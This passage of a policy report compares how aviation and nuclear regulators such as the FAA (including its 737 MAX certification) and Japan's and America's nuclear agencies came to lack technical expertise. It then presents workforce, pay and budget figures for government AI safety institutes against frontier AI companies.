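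Operating knowledge is different from knowing why a particular aircraft is safe. A controller can see that an airliner is descending too fast but cannot tell whether a crack is growing in its wing. The people who know how much load the wing can take, and which assumptions went into the calculation, work for the manufacturer, and every new design gives them more to know. Frontier AI developers have both kinds of knowledge, since they usually design the models and also run the services through which people use them, and governments have no equivalent of air traffic control for those services.

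### How the designee system works

The FAA must approve the design of a new type of airliner before an airline can fly it, a process called type certification. The agency authorizes designees, who are manufacturers' employees or other private individuals, to do part of this work on its behalf. *Improving Aircraft Safety*, a 1980 study by a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council, explains how the system worked for airliners then.

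The manufacturer nominated a designee, usually a senior engineer with 15 to 20 years' experience who already worked on the aircraft. An FAA regional director checked the engineer's record and made the appointment. The manufacturer kept paying the engineer's salary. When acting as a designee, the engineer worked under FAA supervision and had to follow the same requirements and instructions as FAA employees.

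Certification itself took several years:

1. The manufacturer applied, and an FAA team met its engineers to settle which regulations applied and how the company would show that it met them.
2. The company designed and tested the aircraft. Designees checked drawings, calculations and test reports against the regulations, then passed them to the FAA for approval.
3. A board of senior FAA managers reviewed progress and authorized the agency's own pilots to begin test flights.
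4. Once the company had met all the requirements, the board's chairman issued the certificate.

For a wing, a designee might confirm that the company had calculated the stresses correctly and that the parts matched the drawings. The FAA itself chose the rules and analytical criteria, approved the test plan and witnessed major tests. It also kept control of major flight testing, analyses of possible failures, the flight manual and any safety problems that appeared in service.

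The FAA wanted help because its staff was small relative to the work of certifying an aircraft. Boeing expected about 4,000 engineers to work on its new 767 at the peak of the design effort. The FAA had about 370 engineers for certifying aircraft of every type, and its team for a new airliner had 20 to 30 people, most of whom had other duties. Lockheed estimated that certifying one wide-body aircraft required submitting about 300,000 drawings and changes, 2,000 engineering reports and 1,500 letters.

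The system changed in 2005, when the FAA adopted rules that let it authorize a unit inside a company, which manages the individual engineers. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the engineers these units choose.

### What the National Research Council found in 1980

The committee spoke to engineers at the FAA and in industry, and concluded that the industry's engineers were more competent and more up to date. It did not expect the FAA to match them on detailed design, but it complained that senior FAA staff were also not competent enough to make the important judgments. It thought aircraft designs were satisfactory largely because of the companies' skill and the designee system. It found the FAA's questions useful mainly as a checklist, since a company that had to brief the government was less likely to overlook something.

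At the end of a certification, designees handed over stacks of reports, which in most cases FAA staff reviewed only briefly. The agency checked that the design met the existing rules but seldom considered whether those rules were suitable for it. It lagged behind industry in the fairly new fields of composite materials, aircraft electronics and active control systems.

The committee found the two sides more evenly matched in flight testing. It did not say why, but the FAA's pilots regularly flew new aircraft, whereas its engineers mostly read about other people's designs. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's finding that bomb designers needed practice to keep their skill.

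The FAA had not always been so far behind. Two government engineers, Scanlan and Rosenbaum, had written one of the earliest books on flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart. The committee attributed the decline partly to the retirement of people who had grown up with the industry, whose successors found fewer interesting problems. It also blamed civil service rules, too little training, poor support from managers and the scattering of specialists across regional offices. The office that oversaw Douglas and Lockheed had gone nearly a year without a director, a deputy director or a chief engineer.

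These are mostly faults of management and investment, so the study supports the view that public knowledge depends on what a government keeps paying for. The committee thought the decline was reversible. It proposed a central engineering organization that would start with 20 to 30 specialists and take five to seven years to build. It cited the NACA and the nuclear submarine program as public projects that had attracted excellent engineers. A 1975 document in the Ford Library had already recommended moving certification engineering out of the regional directors' control.

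The evidence is limited because the committee relied heavily on conversations and gave no test scores or measure of the errors the FAA had missed. People in industry might also have enjoyed telling the committee how little the government knew. However, the finding that FAA staff only skimmed most of the documents does not depend on anyone's opinion of their intelligence.

### Judging the people who build the aircraft

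The sociologist John Downer thinks better recruitment would solve only part of the problem. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), a working paper that became the article *Trust and technology* (2010), he argues that regulators cannot fully judge a complex aircraft, even with unlimited money, because they lack its builders' tacit knowledge, and so they judge the builders instead.

A regulator can watch an entire engine test and still need the manufacturer's engineers to explain how demanding it was. In one test, engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine, and someone has to decide how heavy the birds should be, how fast they should travel and which part of the engine they should hit. The FAA specified 200 knots and argued that a faster bird could put less stress on the blades. The Air Line Pilots Association doubted this and pointed out that aircraft often fly faster at low altitude.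 The worst speed depends on how a particular blade bends and breaks, which is uncertain.

In Downer's account, the FAA deals with this by judging which engineers are careful, which ones their colleagues trust, and which would report bad news even if it delayed the project. FAA staff hear the gossip and take part in the arguments, so they can often tell when respected engineers have doubts about a design. Downer calls this approach "second-order" regulation. It relies on interactional expertise, Collins and Evans's term for being able to question specialists without being able to do their work.

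Downer also found signs that delegation was spreading to tasks the FAA had meant to keep. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees in its two main certification branches more than quadrupled, while certification staff grew by 31 percent. The number of designees per staff member rose from about three to eleven. By 1993 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that designees were doing 90 to 95 percent of regulatory activities.

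For Boeing's 747-400, the FAA delegated practically all the certification of the flight management system, a computer that helps to plan and fly the route, because the agency's staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or check the results. It delegated much less for aircraft structures, where the technology was older. The difference suggests that tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier in older fields and that regulators can catch up when a technology changes slowly, so Downer's argument seems strongest for new systems.

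Downer acknowledges that judging people also has a weakness. A regulator who listens to the engineering community tends to absorb its idea of safety. Campaigners for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats have argued that many passengers die in crashes they could have survived. They made little progress, partly because aviation engineers and the FAA think of a safe airplane as one that does not crash.

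### The case for and against delegation

The obvious criticism is that designees answer to both the FAA and the manufacturer that employs them. Washington Monthly (1979) complained that manufacturers' employees carried out most inspections and were authorized to judge their own companies' products. In a 2017 report, *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”*, unions representing FAA staff opposed giving manufacturers still more of the work. They said the system already had deficiencies and disputed management's claim that the agency lacked the resources to maintain its level of involvement.

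The National Research Council considered the conflict of interest in 1980 and still called the designee system "not only appropriate but indispensable". It argued that senior engineers care about their reputations and that a company would want most of these checks done anyway. It also relied on the FAA to supervise designees and keep the critical decisions for itself. That last safeguard looks weaker after the 747-400, for which the FAA delegated work it was supposed to keep.

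Defenders add that manufacturers have good commercial reasons to avoid crashes. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, the Douglas DC-10 had such a bad reputation that airlines advertised not flying it. Its maker never fully recovered and eventually merged with Boeing. But the commercial damage came after people had died, and a company whose future depends on a new aircraft may worry more about next year's delivery date than about crashes. Downer accepts that the incentive is real but asks why certification would be needed if it were sufficient.

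Official reviews have tended to criticize how the FAA supervises designees but favor keeping the system. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) found that some FAA offices did not follow agency policy. For instance, inspectors failed to make required annual reviews of the private examiners who test pilots. The auditors found no direct link to specific safety problems, though the patchy records might have made one hard to find. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a committee that the transportation secretary appointed in April 2019 judged FAA certification effective overall and recommended improving how the agency delegates.

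The best argument for delegation is that without it the government would need a second engineering organization, almost as large as the manufacturer's, that never built anything. Its engineers would lose touch with practice unless they kept moving in and out of industry, which would bring back the conflict of interest. This is a good reason to use company engineers, but it does not settle how many of its own people a government needs to supervise them. The 1980 committee plainly thought the FAA had too few good people for that work.

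Aviation regulators can also draw on extensive flight experience, an advantage that does not come from designees or military origins. Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that predictions of a new jetliner's reliability work in practice because manufacturers change designs cautiously and learn from a vast number of flights in similar aircraft. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide such a record. Frontier AI has an enormous number of users, but developers often replace a model within months, which leaves little time to learn how it fails.

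## What accident inquiries show about regulators' knowledge

Accident investigators can often establish what a regulator's staff knew on a particular day by reading staff emails and questioning the people who wrote them. Aviation and nuclear regulators both developed alongside public laboratories and military programs. Inquiries into accidents decades later give some idea of how much expertise from those laboratories and programs was still available to regulators when a difficult case arose.

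A regulator can fail to address a fault even when its engineers understand the technology well. They may never see the document that describes a change, they may answer to a ministry that wants the project to succeed, or they may see the danger and decide not to act. Hiring more experts helps when a regulator lacks knowledge, but may do nothing about these other problems.

Inquiries also follow disasters, so they cannot show how often regulators' experts succeed. When the Finnish, British and French regulators made a manufacturer change the safety controls of a new reactor, no accident followed, so no commission investigated why they had been right. Christopher Hart made a similar point in his covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). He noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights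 over five years, and that US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. Government engineers deserve some of the credit, though it is hard to say how much. A fair test would compare the faults they caught with those they missed, but manufacturers usually fix caught faults quietly, before anyone flies in the aircraft.

### Two investigations of the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

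The FAA asked for the Joint Authorities Technical Review after the Ethiopian crash. Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The FAA's members had played no part in certifying the MAX. The team met for four weeks in all and had two weeks to review Boeing's compliance documents. It relied on Boeing's cooperation, and it never saw the contents of any briefings on MCAS that FAA staff had received. It had no maintenance experts, so it could not judge whether the design suited the people who would maintain it.

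Congressional investigators had more time and more records. Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after 18 months of work, using about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and help from whistleblowers. The dated emails are harder to dismiss than the report's adjectives, some of which a reader might discount because one party's staff wrote it. The two inquiries largely agree about MCAS, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the congressional staff relied on the technical team for several of their conclusions.

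### How MCAS changed

In 2011 Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. The new engines sat further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

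The original version of MCAS worked at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. Later that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

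The minutes of a Boeing meeting three years earlier, in 2013, include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees decided to use the name inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older system that also moved the stabilizer. The description was technically accurate, and one of the FAA's designees at Boeing accepted the plan.

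Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the work to Boeing. It initially delegated about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's designees, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, or about 87 percent. It had planned to keep control of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time it delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

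### What the FAA could have understood

Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about MCAS many times, called the system new and explained that it now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff watched the expanded version during flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS". But Boeing had scattered its descriptions over several documents, which went to separate groups within the agency, and it did not update the certification plans to cover the expansion. Even taken together, Boeing's submissions did not show which signals MCAS relied on or how far it could move the stabilizer.

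According to Boeing's internal papers, in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.

So far this looks mainly like a lack of information. The technical team believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a formal paper on such an unusual use of the stabilizer. It thought the analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The certification process produced 88 of these papers on the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. The team's own work lends its belief some support, since specialists from nine governments and the European Union's regulator found many weaknesses within a few months. But unlike the people who certified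 the aircraft, they knew where to look.

The FAA was also short of expertise. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, some of them possibly beginners, while Boeing's designee organization had about 1,500 people. Two technical staff covered each Boeing program. The agency had very few certification specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

That shortage mattered because the safety case for MCAS depended on how quickly a pilot would react. FAA guidance for test flights often assumed one second to notice a malfunction and three more to respond, and Boeing applied the same figures to ordinary airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so before the pilot stepped in it would have moved

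0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. In a little over nine seconds it would have moved the full 2.5 degrees.

The review team could find no research behind the guidance's four-second assumption, and part of the guidance went back to the autopilots of the 1960s. The team did find FAA studies in which pilots of small aircraft took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. In a NASA study, airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumed. The government had therefore paid for relevant research but failed to use it in its own guidance, which shows that one part of an agency can lack knowledge that another part has.

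Some failures had little to do with what anyone knew. In 2016, 39 percent of the Boeing designees who answered a company survey reported undue pressure. That year, a designee raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation but did not report them to the FAA. After the crashes, the FAA (2021) put reliance on a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands first and second in its list of the aircraft's safety issues. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on other matters, such as lightning protection on Boeing's 787.

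It is harder to blame missing information for the FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, one of the FAA's own analyses gave a rough estimate that the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The FAA did not ground the MAX until three days after the Ethiopian crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

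### The 2020 certification law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move an airliner's critical controls without a command from the crew, and explain how it might fail. The FAA may not delegate work on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The act also forbids managers to interfere with designees and authorizes money for more FAA specialists.

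The results so far are mixed. In 2022 the FAA told Boeing that its safety assessments for a smaller version of the MAX were incomplete, partly because they left out assumptions about human responses. The agency had not questioned such assumptions hard enough for MCAS. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against designees, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoff decisions.

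In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had not put back four bolts. The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its factory staff properly. It also found that the FAA's ineffective audits and enforcement had contributed, because the agency had not made Boeing fix a recurring problem. Recognizing the danger of a missing bolt takes no rare expertise, so this manufacturing fault offers little evidence on whether the FAA now understands new designs better. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the airworthiness certificates that finished aircraft need before delivery.

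### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and knocked out most of its electricity supply. Three reactors melted down. Several bodies then investigated (International House of Japan, 2026). The most useful investigation for judging the regulators came from an independent commission that Japan's parliament created later that year, the first in the country's constitutional history. It could legally demand documents and did not answer to the ministries it was investigating. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, chaired the commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012.

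The commission called the accident man-made. It concluded that the regulators lacked both the expertise and the commitment to keep nuclear power safe. The utilities knew more than the officials who supervised them, and used this advantage to delay or soften new rules. In the early 1990s, for example, a government working group considered whether reactors should be able to survive a long loss of power, and asked the utilities to help draft the reasons for not requiring this.

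The obvious rival explanation is a conflict of interest. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. But this explanation is difficult to separate from ignorance, because a conflict of interest can produce ignorance. Officials rotated through the large ministry every few years, which left them little time to master reactor engineering, and the ministry had little reason to change this practice since it wanted reactors to run.

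But the regulators were well informed on some crucial points. According to the parliamentary commission, both the agency and TEPCO, the utility that ran the station, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency also knew, as TEPCO did not, how American plants prepared to cool their reactors if a terrorist attack destroyed the normal equipment, but it did not tell the utilities. The commission thought that the accident might have been preventable if the agency had passed this on and TEPCO had followed the American example.

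The government's inquiry also treated such problems separately. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2012) has separate sections on the safety regulators, TEPCO's competence, and aligning with international practices such as the IAEA's standards. The committee considered forming a team on legal regulation but decided that its three existing teams were already raising the necessary issues.

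Japan fits neither the argument from origin nor its rival well. It never built nuclear weapons, and General Electric supplied the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. Finland also had imported reactors and no weapons program, yet its regulator could overrule a manufacturer. Japan had a national atomic research institute from 1956, so public money alone evidently does not produce a strong regulator. Much seems to depend on where the experts work, how long they stay and whom they answer to. In 2012 Japan moved nuclear regulation out of the economy ministry and restricted the transfer of regulatory staff back to agencies that promote nuclear power. Two years later the new regulator absorbed the government's nuclear safety support organization, which gave it more technical staff of its own.

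### Three Mile Island

The American regulator had much stronger roots in a state program. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the NRC was four years old and had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff. President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Another member, Theodore Taylor, had designed nuclear weapons. Congress gave the commission power to subpoena witnesses, and the commission took more than 150 depositions before reporting that October.

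The accident began with minor faults. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. That reactor was running at low power, and its operators found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that other operators might make the same mistake, but the company did not send the warning to its customers. An NRC inspector was also worried and spent months trying to interest his superiors in the Ohio incident. He finally got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident in Pennsylvania.

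The agency thus employed someone who had seen part of the danger. A large government-funded study had also found, in 1975, that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the huge pipe breaks that dominated licensing. The NRC made little use of either. Kemeny's commission found that the agency concentrated on equipment, neglected the people who operated it, and had no systematic way to learn from incidents at operating plants. Some of the old Atomic Energy Commission's enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power had also survived the split. Kemeny's commission concluded that the NRC, with its organization, staff and attitudes at the time, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

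The NRC still had state-born expertise to call on, in capable people and national laboratories. But much of that expertise concerned how reactors behave in extreme accidents, and the agency knew less about how a tired shift crew reads a confusing control panel. Forty years later, the FAA had a similar gap with MCAS. A regulator may keep the knowledge it started with and still fall behind when the main danger changes.

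### The industry's own experts

The Kemeny commission also urged the industry to set and police its own safety standards. The utilities were already planning to do so, and in December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Although INPO was private, much of its early expertise came from the navy. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*.

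INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, usually including engineers on loan from other utilities. They watch people work, compare what they see with good practice elsewhere and give the plant a confidential rating. The chief executives learn one another's ratings at private meetings, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of the people whose opinion matters most. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the ratings to set premiums. INPO also circulates incident reports, which should keep a warning like the one at Babcock & Wilcox from staying within a single company.

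Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to about one in the mid-1990s. INPO probably helped, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. Peer pressure also has limits. INPO criticized the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without getting enough change, and in 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors also both missed corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

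In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons for AI developers from voluntary initiatives in aviation and four from those in nuclear power. They use regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They argue that voluntary initiatives can apply the expertise and resources of frontier AI firms to emerging risks. They make five recommendations to industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023, and a consortium convened by the US AI Safety Institute. They make another two to national regulators, so they evidently do not expect the firms to manage these risks alone.

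INPO had some advantages that an AI consortium would lack. American utilities in 1979 mostly served separate regions, so an engineer visiting another company's plant was rarely looking at a competitor's secrets. Each company also had reason to fear that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely. A serious accident at one might damage the whole industry, or it might send its customers to a rival.

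Confidentiality would also be a problem. Utilities are candid with INPO partly because it does not publish its findings. If AI developers copied this arrangement, their engineers might learn a great deal from one another while a government's nominee to an expert standards committee heard none of it. The NRC avoids the worst of this problem because its staff can read INPO's evaluations at the plants and it has its own inspectors there.

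## Workforce figures: where frontier AI experts work and what governments can offer them

No state is publicly known to have trained a frontier AI model itself, so governments that want people with that experience have to recruit them from companies. Governments did, however, pay for much of the research that made the models possible.

### Public money and early AI research

In 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed with money from the Office of Naval Research. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights, and this one learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. In 1986, again with some funding from the Office of Naval Research, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams explained in *Nature* how to adjust the weights in a network with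 several layers by working backward from the error in its output. Companies still train their models this way.

The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), spent more. From the 1960s it supported AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University, at first letting the researchers choose most of their own problems and later giving more direction. In 1971 it began a five-year program to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and in 1976 a Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy reached the target. A larger program, Strategic Computing, spent about $1 billion over the decade from 1983 on goals such as a self-driving military vehicle.

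The National Science Foundation mostly paid for projects that professors proposed. It helped fund ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs built by Fei-Fei Li's group, first at Princeton and then at Stanford. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on about 1.2 million of these photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games, and easily won an annual image-recognition contest. Hinton, one of the three, had left the United States for Canada in 1987 partly because he disliked depending on military money.

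Company laboratories such as those of IBM and AT&T also contributed to machine learning, so the field as a whole has mixed origins. Only the knowledge of how to train, scale and operate the largest models is privately born.

### What the companies added

Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013 and DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in 2017. Three years later Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as its size, its data and the computation spent on training increase. The amount of computation follows a simple approximation:

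C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it processes in training. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

The Toronto network of 2012 needed roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Over the next eight years, the computation required grew by a factor of about 600,000, to an amount few universities could pay for.

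Anyone can look up the formula, but the companies learned the practical side, such as which data to throw away, what to do when a training run becomes unstable, and how to serve a model to millions of people while watching for misuse. In 2024, Meta published an unusually detailed paper on training its Llama 3 model, but an engineer who has kept such a run going knows things that a reader of the paper does not. Meta used up to 16,384 chips at once, and unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times during one 54-day period, or about once every three hours.

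People outside the large companies have gained some of this expertise too. In 2022 a research collaboration organized by the company Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model about the size of GPT-3, on a French public supercomputer. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 two years earlier, and by 2022 the leading companies were moving on to larger models.

### Who makes the notable models

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, has the most widely used count of notable AI models by type of developer. Of 95 notable models from 2025, companies alone made 87, or 91.6 percent. Companies and universities jointly made five, other organizations made two, and universities alone made one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

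The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or attract many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. Epoch AI may yet add a few university models from 2025, because citations take time to accumulate, and any classified government models would be missing. But the list also counts a small university model the same as one that cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, so it probably understates companies' share of the experience with very large models.

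*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, which cover notable models rather than the largest ones. Still, the two sets of figures leave little doubt that the shift to industry was mostly complete before governments set up AI testing institutes in 2023.

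Companies also publish less about how they build models. Developers released 80 of the 95 models from 2025 without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as were released without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders can often estimate the training computation from the hardware, but that does little to explain why a model behaves as it does.

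The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, gives some reason to doubt how far behind outsiders are. It publishes its data and code, and its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think matched xAI's Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times larger, on several benchmarks. A government could learn a good deal from such open work. But the builders of a small model can match a large one on a few tests without having faced the problems of training and running a model that size.

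Most of the governments that might nominate someone to an international committee have no frontier developer in their own country to hire from. Institutions in the United States made 50 of the notable models, those in China 30 and those in South Korea five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The British figure is probably misleading, because Epoch AI's data credits DeepMind's work to Google, though many of the people who do it live in London.

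### Where new PhDs go

The United States and Canada have better records of where AI researchers start their careers. Stanford HAI uses the Computing Research Association's annual survey of university computing departments. Of the new AI PhDs in 2024, 288 (62.75 percent) went to industry, 145 (31.59 percent) to academia and 9 (1.96 percent) to government. The rest were self-employed, unemployed or in some other position. Stanford HAI also gives industry's share as 65 percent, calculated without these people.

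In 2010 industry hired 76 and academia 72. By 2022 industry was hiring 280 and academia 79. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry's share was only 21 percent in 2004. Since 2022, however, most of the growth has been in universities, where hiring rose by 66 in two years, compared with eight in industry and six in government. This is useful to governments because a professor can sit on a committee without drawing a salary from a company the rules would bind.

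From 2010 to 2024, government hired 77 of these graduates, or about 2 percent, and never more than nine in one year.

That dismal-looking result is weaker evidence about committees than it seems. The survey records only first jobs, so it misses people who join a government institute after five years at a company, the career a committee would value most. It also misses physicists and self-taught programmers, who have been important at AI companies, and everyone who studied in Europe or Asia. Many of the PhDs it includes may never have worked on a large language model.

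A committee also needs few people. If thirty governments each nominated one specialist, the AI companies could lose that many with no noticeable effect. The shortage is more serious in the offices that support the nominees, where governments need dozens of people to run tests and read technical documents. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar trouble hiring in 1948, but an engineer who turned it down had no private reactor developer to join instead.

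### What governments pay

Staff below senior leadership at the UK's AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. When the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated what the American center should cost, it used $195,200 for technical salaries, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has special authority to pay senior researchers more.

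The European Union offers less. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) found that job postings for the office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, though its staff pay little tax. Technical workers at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures, and a few earned hundreds of millions of dollars. A package of $1 million is about five times the British ceiling and more than eight times the highest salary in the EU postings.

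These company figures come from reporters and cover the best-known firms. They probably include shares, which may lose value. Nobody has published a survey comparing pay for people of equal skill in the two sectors. The pay gap for an ordinary engineer could be much smaller, but a government could hardly close it for the most sought-after people without paying them many times what it pays its ministers.

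Some very well-qualified people have taken government jobs despite the lower salary. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became head of AI safety at the American center. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose the British institute over a technology job in San Francisco, leads its team that tries to break through models' safeguards.

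Some of the British staff call their time there a "tour of duty". People who give up that much money probably worry about AI more than the average engineer does. That worry may make them harder for companies to win over, but a company unhappy with a test result could also cite it to question their neutrality.

Rules on nationality and contracts shrink the pool further. The British institute advertises that it can take nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. NIST requires US citizenship for jobs at the American center and expects in-person work in Washington or San Francisco. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also lists guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, which may let in some people who would not or could not become federal employees.

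The EU requires applicants to be citizens of a member state. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from specialists in, among other fields, the "large scale pre-training and post-training" of language models. This knowledge arose in companies. The contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years, and candidates may have to sit a multiple-choice test before an interview. In 2025 Transformer learned of applicants who had taken other jobs while they waited. At least two people had left the AI Office for the British institute that year.

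### Staff and budgets

The three main Western bodies report staff numbers for different dates and count different things. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff, and now reports more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times wrote in 2026 that it had "roughly 100 employees", which probably refers to the technical staff alone. The institute has £66 million per financial year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

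The American center has far less. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a center for "super intelligence". According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put the British budget at almost six times the American one. The difference comes from a $10 million loan spread over two years, which raises the American total for fiscal 2026 to about $15 million. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, £66 million is about $88 million:

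88 ÷ 10 = 8.8 without the loan, and 88 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.9 with it

Transformer also found that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American center. If the British institute still had about 250 people, the American center had at most about 80.

The Institute for Progress estimated that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for outside contracts or extra computing. It thought the center would need $26 million for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was $27 million, while a bill in the House of Representatives would authorize $20 million.

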